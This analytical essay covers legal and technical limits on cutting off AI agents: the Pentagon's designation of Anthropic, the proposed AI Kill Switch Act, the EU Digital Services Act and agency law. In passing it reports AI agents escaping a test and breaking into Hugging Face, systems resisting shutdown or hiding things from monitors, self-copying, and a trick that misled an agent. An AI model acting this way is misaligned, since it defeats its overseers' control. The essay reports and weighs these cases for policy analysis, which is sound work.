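Microsoft had good reason to be cautious. An American company that provides services to a sanctioned person risks a fine, and its staff risk up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The terms are so broad that specialists who follow the court still ask what "providing services" means. A company in this position will tend to cut off more people than the law requires, as with the June 2026 order against two AI models. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, has been talking to its suppliers to prevent this.

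The sanctions haven't stopped the court's investigations. The court is replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software developed by a German public company, but changing suppliers takes a long time, and it still used Microsoft products after announcing the move. If the court had relied on AI agents that logged in with Khan's account, the agents would presumably have stopped when he lost access, along with any work colleagues had delegated through them.

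### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026

In the best-documented case, the US government targeted an AI company, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

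On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its remaining restrictions on Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account and notes that neither side disputes it.

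Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under a literal reading of this ban, a bookshop that sold atlases to an army base could not have used a Claude agent to book couriers. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for this wider ban.

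Federal agencies acted before anyone had tested the orders in court. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The staff who lost access were collateral damage, since they had taken no part in the dispute.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had demanded a say in operational decisions and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that it opposed domestic mass surveillance in principle, and that it had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

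Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By early April | District court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the wider bans and one designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Strikes down the wider bans and the first designation |
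| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped defending its main technical argument, because the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that a contract was "very close".

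The appeals court took nearly the opposite view. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

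Katsas's worry may still hold despite Lin's finding about remote access, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. But any supplier's model might refuse something, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the argument by Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon can buy another product if it dislikes the results. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers freely.

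On the published record, Lin has the better explanation of why the government went further than that. A buyer that feared sabotage would be unlikely to keep negotiating with the supplier or using its product for six months. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't depend entirely on motive. If the law allows the Pentagon to exclude any supplier whose restrictions might interfere with an operation, Anthropic's restrictions could be grounds for exclusion even though the officials were also angry.

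On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

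The case also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to contest a cutoff in a country with independent courts. Anthropic sued on 9 March. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but it declined to interfere during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". The court agreed to expedite the case but ruled 200 days after the lawsuit was filed, by which time the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed.

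The court in San Francisco was much faster, granting temporary relief within about a month. Even that would be too late for a campaign that loses its agents in the last week before a vote. Few bookshops could afford to fight two lawsuits at once, as Anthropic could.

### What US courts do about informal pressure

Both courts had a published order to examine. For informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official, the main US precedent is NRA v. Vullo, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

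The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not coerce them into punishing it for its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider how the official worded the request, whether the official had power over the company and mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the request as a threat. Threatening to prosecute Apple's and Google's local staff would clearly be coercion by this test, but American courts have no authority over Russian officials.

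In the bookshop's case, a phone call about the provider's data centre would probably count too, but the bookseller would have to find out about it and then show that it caused the cutoff. In Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month after Vullo, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't adequately link their own treatment to that pressure. The companies had been removing similar posts under their own policies anyway.

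A victim with good evidence may still get no money. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. The precedent the NRA won should deter later officials, but it did little for the NRA.

### ICANN's refusal, 2022

Companies and other organisations can also refuse such requests, as ICANN did in 2022. ICANN is the US-based non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked it to revoke Russia's national domain endings, including .ru, and to help revoke the certificates of websites that used them. He also asked it to shut down the Russian copies of the root servers, which hold the top-level directory of domain names. Fedorov argued that this would help people find reliable information elsewhere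 and limit Russian propaganda.

Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March. He said that ICANN follows internationally agreed policies and can't disconnect a country's domain on its own, that it doesn't control website certificates, and that many independent organisations run the root servers. He also argued that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep the internet working. If it took sides once, even for a good cause, people would stop trusting it to run a shared system. Cutting off Russians would also make it harder for them to read anything except propaganda.

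Fedorov had a much more sympathetic case than the officials who acted against Smart Voting, since his country was under attack. But the roughly 5 million .ru domains included those of hospitals, shops and Russians who opposed the war. Revoking them all would have cut people off en masse by nationality, and very few of the domains were military targets.

ICANN's example may be hard for an AI provider to follow. Ukraine couldn't fine ICANN or arrest its staff, whereas Apple, Google and Microsoft all faced penalties from governments with power over them. ICANN could also truthfully answer that it had no power to do most of what Fedorov wanted, which an AI provider that can cut off any customer in seconds could not. The provider could make a similar answer possible by designing its systems so that no single employee or office can carry out a mass cutoff, but this would also make it slower to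 stop a real attack.

### Registers that link agents to operators

There seems to be no well-known case of a government having a dissenter's AI agent revoked. The closest cases are the Telegram bots, which were automated but not necessarily AI agents, and the designation of Anthropic, where the critic was the model's supplier. The targets were all easy to identify, because app stores listed Smart Voting's app under Navalny's name, the Ukrainian bots were official, and Anthropic had published its objections.

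Ordinary supporters are harder to find, but a register of agents would make finding them easier. Suppose a country has 10 million agents, and the law requires each to carry a number that a central register links to its operator. The governing party obtains an opposition party's list of 40,000 donors and compares it with the register. If 3,000 of the donors use agents, an official can get those agents' numbers within minutes and send them to the providers as a list of security risks.

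Without the register, the official would have to ask every provider to search its customer records, or else cut off a much larger group, including many of the government's supporters, who would complain. The risk of such a backlash restrained Russia to some extent in 2018, when it blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses in an attempt to stop Telegram. Unrelated services failed, Telegram mostly kept working, and Russia formally gave up in 2020. Collateral damage is bad for the people it hits, but it also makes repression harder. A good register would make repression easier by letting the government target its opponents precisely.

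A register would let a courier that notices strange bookings call the bookseller before closing her account, and let a provider warn operators before revoking their keys. It would help less against serious attackers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, used stolen credentials, so a register might have pointed to the victims of the theft. Honest operators would be the easiest to find because they would register accurately.

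American law has recognised a similar danger in membership lists. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court allowed a civil rights group to withhold its members' names from the state because people on such lists had suffered reprisals. A government could reduce this danger in a register by leaving operators' names with the providers and requiring a court order for each one. An official could still identify a fraudster but couldn't match 40,000 donors at once. This safeguard would add hours or days when many suspicious agents had to be traced quickly, and it would depend on providers resisting the kind of pressure that Apple and Google gave in to.

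### The case for fast powers

Governments reply that they need to be able to stop dangerous agents quickly, and that an agent cutoff adds little to their existing powers to arrest people, freeze bank accounts and ban organisations. A narrow law on AI agents won't deter a ruler who is willing to jail an opposition leader.

This reply is partly right. Russia didn't need a special cutoff law to pressure Apple and Google, and the US government didn't have to pass a new law before it designated Anthropic. Refusing to create new cutoff powers therefore wouldn't prevent abuse. It might even push officials towards informal pressure, which is harder to challenge than an order.

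But broader powers don't fully replace narrow ones. By September 2021, Russia had already jailed Navalny, outlawed his organisations and blocked the campaign's website, and officials still thought the app was worth confronting two of the world's largest companies over. They could have blocked the app stores, but that would have affected millions of Russians who had no interest in Smart Voting. A power to remove one app or one person's agents is more useful for repression because almost nobody else notices its use.

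Existing powers also come with conditions that a new one might lack. The law that Lin considered covers only sensitive national security systems, and before using it the Pentagon has to consult its procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin could enforce those limits when Hegseth tried to ban all business with Anthropic.

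The argument that governments must act quickly is weaker in these cases than in general. A government that had to wait for a hearing could not have acted in time against the agents that broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, the Russian authorities had known about Smart Voting for years, and the deadline they cared about was the election. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic for months and then gave itself six months to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that excused acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. It contrasted the case with freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, where advance warning would let the group move it.

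These cases come from a list of suspected abuses, so they can't show how often governments need to act within hours. They do suggest a useful test for any urgent cutoff: whether the target could do serious damage while somebody hears its side. An agent breaking into a hospital's computers clearly could, but waiting another week is unlikely to matter when the target is a company that has been arguing with the government in the newspapers since January.

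Whether to allow fast cutoffs of political campaigns' agents is hardest to decide just before an election, when a cutoff does the most political damage and an attacker has the most to gain. Exempting campaigns would protect them from the government, but criminals or a foreign government could then hijack a campaign's agent and use it to send voters to the wrong polling stations, which the provider would have to stop within minutes. The provider could limit the damage by blocking only the false messages and leaving the campaign's other agents alone, but somebody would still have to decide quickly which messages were false.

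## Notice, appeal and compensation in law

Even careful urgent decisions will sometimes be wrong, and the operator will then want to know why its agents stopped, who can restart them and who will pay for the damage. The answers depend mainly on who ordered the cutoff. The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes something from them, although in an emergency it can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. A private company owes its customers only what it promised by contract and what statutes require.

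### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress hasn't passed a law on switching off AI systems. A leading proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so after certain incidents.

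Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants to pass it before the new Congress takes over in January, because after that it would have to be reintroduced. In September the Senate blocked a separate bill to require an emergency off switch, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

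The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, if the computing power used to develop the system is worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. DHS would update these definitions every year. The bookshop's vendor would be far too small to qualify, but the company that runs the model behind its agents would probably qualify.

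DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside structured testing.

| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
| --- | --- |
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| Unintended conduct that kills people or causes economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or off switch | None |
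| Loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend | None |

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a system that gets unauthorised access to its own weights, but they aren't a complete list. The definition arguably covers the rival's delivery-note trick, because neither the bookseller nor the developer intended what the agent did. If so, an attacker could create the legal grounds for an order by tricking one agent, even if it did only a few hundred dollars of damage.

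The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting a model down for everyone over some courier bookings. But this test doesn't explicitly cover harm to bystanders. When DHS writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, it has to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It also has to consider requiring a way to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the system, but it could decide against this.

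In other ways the power is narrower than the sponsors suggest. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the government's June order against Anthropic's models. It describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself requires that an incident "has occurred".

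DHS probably couldn't have used the power in either case. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. In the June case, researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but no covered incident was publicly known.

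### What an order would require, and who could challenge it

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and usage records, confirm that it had complied, and notify each operator or user "to the extent practicable".

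The company could send this notice after the cutoff. The company would have to describe the order and its possible effects, but not why DHS had issued it. If the bookshop bought its agents through a vendor, the AI company might know only the vendor, which would have no duty under the bill to pass the notice on. The bookseller couldn't easily find out the reasons later either, because the bill exempts non-public information that companies give DHS from freedom-of-information requests. DHS would have to explain its decision to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that report and doesn't require DHS to publish it.

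The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and the court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon even after agreeing to expedite it.

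Only the company could use this procedure. It might have good reasons not to, for example if it was negotiating with the government over something else. Anthropic negotiated over the June order, and one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court.

A customer could try suing DHS under general administrative law, but the precedents aren't encouraging. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let milk handlers challenge government price orders but didn't mention consumers. The Court concluded that Congress had meant to bar consumers from challenging the orders, and a court could read H.R. 9917 the same way.

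A constitutional claim to a hearing might fail too. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's approval for public funding, so residents who depended on the funding would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A bookshop that loses its agents when DHS shuts down the model is in much the same position. The shop would have a better case if DHS had ordered the company to suspend the shop's own account.

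The penalties also encourage companies to cut off too many people. A company that violated an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but the bill has no penalty for cutting off more people than DHS asked and doesn't require anyone to compensate those wrongly cut off. If a wrongful cutoff costs a shop $500, the company could cut off 40,000 innocent shops before their losses matched one day's maximum fine.

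### Suspending a "use pattern"

The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk. This requirement has received less attention than the off switch. The risk could be a covered incident, a violation of any law or a violation of the company's own terms of service.

The bill doesn't define "use pattern". The term might cover all agents that send thousands of login attempts a minute, which would be sensible to stop, but it might also cover all agents that book couriers at night, or all agents that send bulk political email.

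This provision requires building a tool and appears in a different subsection from the power to issue orders. The better reading is that the Secretary couldn't order a suspension just because an account might break the terms of service. If the Secretary could, there would be little point in limiting emergency orders to covered incidents.

The two provisions connect once an incident has occurred, because an order may then include any action that companies must be able to carry out. DHS could try to use an incident involving one agent to suspend unrelated accounts that might be breaking the terms of service. That should fail the proportionality test, but the bill's appeal procedure allows only the company to raise that objection.

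A company could use the capability even without an order. Suppose an official tells an AI company that the Secretary has identified the bookshop's political emails as a risky use pattern. The company has the tool ready and suspends the shop under its own terms. The bill's rules on notice, reconsideration and court review depend on an order, so they would not apply. The bookseller would have to prove that the official coerced the company, which is difficult, as earlier cases of informal pressure show. Congress could reduce this risk by removing the Secretary from that clause, or by requiring a formal order with reasons whenever the Secretary identifies an account or pattern.

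### Arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that companies may need to stop a dangerous system quickly and that no law ensures they can. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares the requirement to brakes, which let people drive faster. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters support an off switch, but weaker evidence that they support letting DHS decide when to use it.

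The procedure in H.R. 9917 is clearly better than what happened in June, when, as Rozenshtein complained, the government had no proper standard for shutting down Anthropic's models. The bill specifies who decides, what has to happen first and how the company can appeal. But it wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law again if the government found the new conditions inconvenient.

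Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue nearly the opposite in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), saying that a kill switch wouldn't solve the problem its supporters fear and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They describe an imaginary rogue AI that has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can keep working when something fails.

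Supporters can reply that a company would use the switch before the AI had taken over its servers. The bill also treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, so DHS could act before anyone was hurt. This is a fair answer for most failures, but not for an AI that hides its preparations well. In July, OpenAI's main problem was finding out what its agents were doing. The agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Better monitoring would have shortened that time more than a legal duty to have an off switch would have.

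Bill Gates also prefers mandatory monitoring. Giella quotes his argument that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The July agents did take over other people's computers, so only whether such systems can be shut down is still in doubt. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Anthropic research, published in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A provider's off switch would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

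An opinion piece in CyberScoop objects that the bill would build a point of failure into technology that banks and online shops increasingly depend on. Providers can already switch off their models, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but the bill would require every large provider to maintain that ability and would let DHS order its use. A mistake at DHS could then affect several providers at once, which no single company's mistake can do.

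*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that the kill switches lawmakers want leave it dangerously unclear who uses them, what they shut off and when that is justified. H.R. 9917 does specify who decides. The other two criticisms are stronger, since a use pattern could be almost anything and loss of control needn't involve any harm. Supporters might answer that Congress can't foresee every dangerous behaviour, so DHS needs broad definitions. That would be easier to accept if people who lost access could challenge how DHS applied those definitions.

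### Restraining orders without notice

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the opponent if sworn facts clearly show that the applicant would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the opponent could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the opponent shouldn't be told. Microsoft used this procedure to seize No-IP's domains in 2014.

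The judge must record the reasons for the order and for the lack of notice. The order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause, normally for no more than another 14, or the opponent agrees to a longer extension. The opponent can ask the court to lift the order after giving the applicant two days' notice, or less if the court allows. These conditions are much stricter than those in H.R. 9917, which would let a shutdown continue indefinitely unless the Secretary or the D.C. Circuit ended it.

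The applicant normally has to provide security, which is money or a guarantee to compensate any party that the order wrongly restrains. In 1990 Nintendo obtained a preliminary injunction (a longer-lasting order made after both sides have been heard) to stop the toy company Galoob from selling a device that altered Nintendo's games. Galoob eventually won and received the full $15 million security, and an appeals court upheld the award in 1994.

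The security covers only parties to the case, so it would have been little use to No-IP's users, most of whom had never heard of the lawsuit. Its amount also usually limits what the wrongly restrained party can recover. If a judge sets security at $10,000 and the order costs a company $100,000, the company probably bears the other $90,000. The federal government doesn't have to provide security.

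An operator can also ask for a restraining order to keep its agents running, as a DigiCert customer did in 2024 to stop the revocation of its certificates. The main obstacle for a small shop is proving irreparable harm, because courts usually consider a loss reparable if money can make up for it, as it can for $500 in late parcels. An operator whose agent manages hospital appointments would have a much better chance.

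The shop also needs a legal claim against the provider. Its contract probably lets the provider suspend accounts on suspicion and limits compensation, often to the past year's fees. A shop that pays $50 a month could then recover at most $600, and many contracts exclude lost profits.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

European law gives some users rights against a private company's decision even if the contract doesn't. The Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users, and has extra rules for online platforms, which also make that information available to the public.

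Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the terms of service. The user must receive the reasons by the date the suspension takes effect. The service must state the facts behind its decision, the rule the user allegedly broke and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it used automated tools and, where relevant, whether it acted on a report.

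That would help with a provoked cutoff. If a rival had reported the bookshop, the bookseller would at least learn that someone had reported it, though the service has to name the reporter only where strictly necessary. In the forged-key case, Symantec never told the certificate's owner that there had been a report.

Under Article 20, users can complain about a platform's decision free of charge for at least six months after it is made. Qualified staff have to supervise the response, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software. The platform has to reverse a wrong decision "without undue delay", but the law sets no fixed deadline.

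A user can also go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The body normally has to decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

Article 23 addresses abuse by requiring platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This could deter a competitor who files complaints every week, but it doesn't cover someone who sends one convincing forgery just before Christmas, because that is neither frequent nor manifestly unfounded. Article 23 also doesn't make false reporters pay for the damage, whereas under American copyright law, someone who knowingly makes a false infringement claim can be liable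 for the losses it causes.

These rules protect people and organisations, so an AI agent has no rights of its own under them. Its operator may have rights, depending on who revoked the agent.

| Who cuts off the agent | Must it give reasons under Article 17? | Do Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An online marketplace where the shop lists its books | Yes, if the listings are the problem | Yes, unless the marketplace is a small business |
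| A cloud company that stores the agent's software and data | Yes, if the stored material is the problem | Usually not |
| An AI model provider | Disputed | Probably not |
| A courier | No | No |

It is disputed whether AI model providers are hosts, which store information at a user's request, or mainly generate new answers. A provider that keeps a customer's files looks more like a host than one that deletes each question after answering it. Even a provider that is clearly a host might not have to give reasons under Article 17 for suspending an agent over a stolen key, because the problem would be the credential and not any content.

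Article 17 also excludes official orders to act against illegal content. Article 9 covers those, and requires the service to tell the user about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it, no later than when it carries the order out. This is more than H.R. 9917 would give an American user. But an order to shut down a whole model because it was dangerous probably wouldn't count as an order against a particular user's content.

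Users can claim compensation under Article 54 of the Digital Services Act if a service causes them loss by breaking the Act. A wrong decision isn't necessarily a breach. If a marketplace wrongly suspends a shop's account but gives proper reasons, considers the complaint carefully and restores the account after ten days, the shop may have no claim for its lost sales.

### When somebody relied on the agent

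People who deal with an agent before they hear of its revocation can also lose money. Suppose the bookseller withdraws her purchasing agent's authority at 6 p.m., but one of the agent's tokens still works. At 6:10 the agent uses it to order $2,000 of books from a publisher, which ships them immediately.

The law on human agents is fairly clear. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says that ending an agent's authority doesn't automatically end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts while an outsider can still reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act. The bookseller would have to pay if the publisher had dealt with the agent for months and didn't know its authority had ended. If she had told the publisher at 6:05, the publisher would have dispatched the books at its own risk.

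American law treats an AI agent more like a tool. It isn't an agent in this legal sense, because software can't be a legal person. Every state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviews the deal. Courts would probably reach a similar result for the publisher, but they have decided few cases about AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

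The bookseller's position is weaker if the AI provider cuts the agent off but she hasn't withdrawn its authority. The order at 6:10 is still an order from her shop. Collections the agent booked earlier are also binding, so the courier can charge for a wasted trip. The bookseller pays the courier and can try to recover the money from the AI provider, but the provider's contract probably limits its liability.

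The bookseller generally shouldn't have to pay for orders placed by a thief who copied the shop's key, because the thief has no authority from her. She might still be liable if her carelessness made the orders look genuine, but the publisher would have to show what she had done wrong, and the records might not help much. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had validly given it that authority.

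US credit card law has a simpler rule for theft. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised purchases made before telling the card company, and nothing for later ones. A similar rule for agents would encourage operators to report stolen keys quickly and providers to act on the reports. It would cost providers money, which they would probably recover through higher prices. It would also require a reliable record of when each report arrived.

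It's harder to decide when other companies should count as having been told. If the provider only had to publish a list of revoked credentials, the publisher would have to check it before every order and would bear the loss whenever its check failed. A duty to tell each company individually would require the provider to know which companies dealt with the agent. The rule for human agents avoids this choice because it depends on what was reasonable, but a court may take years to decide what was reasonable for two pieces of software.

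People harmed indirectly by an agent's revocation usually get nothing. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock negligently damaged a ship's propeller, and a company that had hired the ship couldn't use it during the repairs. The Supreme Court refused to make the dock pay the company, because the dock had no contract with it and hadn't damaged its property. A café that orders its books through the bookshop's agent would face the same objection if it sued the AI provider. Courts worry that without this rule, one mistake could lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. That worry is reasonable for mass revocation, but the rule also means that a provider pays for only a small part of the harm it causes.

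Compensation from the government is unlikely too. During the First World War, the government took over a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court decided that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract, so it owed the customer nothing. If DHS ordered an AI company to shut down a model, the government would probably owe the company's customers nothing either.

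### From Friday evening to Monday morning

Suppose the bookshop's agents stop at 6 p.m. on a Friday, though nobody at the shop has done anything wrong, and late parcels and refunds cost it $500 by Monday. The table compares what the shop would have by 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, if H.R. 9917 were law.

| Cause of the cutoff | What the shop has by Monday at 9 a.m. | Next deadline | Who bears the $500 |
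| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DHS orders the AI provider to shut down the model | A notice without reasons, if practicable | DHS answers any petition from the provider by the next Friday | The shop |
| A court order without notice, with the shop as a defendant | The order and the judge's reasons, and possibly a hearing that day | The order expires within 14 days unless extended | The applicant's security, if the shop wins |
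| A court order against the shop's vendor only | Whatever the vendor passes on | The same 14 days | The shop |
| An EU marketplace suspends the account over a listing | Reasons, and a free way to complain | An outside body normally decides within 90 days of a complaint | The shop, unless the marketplace broke the law |
| A US AI provider suspends the account under its terms | Often an automatic email and an appeal form | None | Usually the shop |

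In the DHS case, the provider's time to petition runs out at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most of the shop's staff are back at work. If the provider petitions immediately, DHS has until Wednesday evening to answer. The bookseller can't file a petition, but she can call the provider and urge it to file one, and the provider may listen if enough customers call.

She gets the most from the court order that names her shop. If she finds a lawyer on Saturday who files a motion the same day, a judge could hear it on Monday, though that is optimistic for a small business. A company can't appear in federal court without a lawyer, and an emergency motion would almost certainly cost more than the $500 she is trying to save.

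An EU marketplace that suspends a seller's account on Friday has to give her its reasons that day, even if nobody there reads complaints until Monday. Knowing the reason may help her more than the right to an outside decision 90 days later. If the marketplace has mistaken a novel's title for a banned product, she can change the listing that night and ask for her account back.

None of these rules guarantees that her agents will be running by Monday. If only one model is down, she can probably get them working sooner by switching to another. If the provider has suspended her account, she could later take the $500 claim to a small-claims court, provided the contract allows such claims, and she wouldn't need a lawyer. She would have to show that the provider broke the contract, which it may not have done if the contract lets it suspend accounts on suspicion.

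## Technical and procedural limits on mass revocation

The law rarely gets revoked agents running again within days, so it would help to make revocations smaller, shorter or easier to undo. Companies already use some methods for this, mostly for website certificates and software updates, while others are only proposals. Many of these methods slow revocation down, and whether that is acceptable depends on how fast the harm is growing.

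### What a delay costs

In a toy model with invented numbers, the harm doubles every 30 minutes until somebody stops the agents. A review that takes t minutes multiplies the harm by 2^(t/30) if the agents keep running during it.

| Length of review | Harm doubles every 30 minutes | Harm doubles every day | Harm doubles every week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | × 1.26 | × 1.005 | × 1.0007 |
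| 1 hour | × 4 | × 1.03 | × 1.004 |
| 5 hours | × 1,024 | × 1.16 | × 1.02 |

A five-hour review would be disastrous in the fast incident but would add almost no harm in the slowest one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule can leave a dangerous agent running for about an hour, long enough for the harm in the fast incident to quadruple.

The model overstates the damage from long delays, because damage doesn't keep doubling forever. After 24 hours the multiplier is about 281 trillion, which would turn one dollar of damage into more than the world produces in a year. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged 160 actions an hour, so at that rate a five-hour delay would have added 800 actions to the 17,600 they took. But some actions matter much more than others, and a few hours' delay could give an intruder time to become an administrator.

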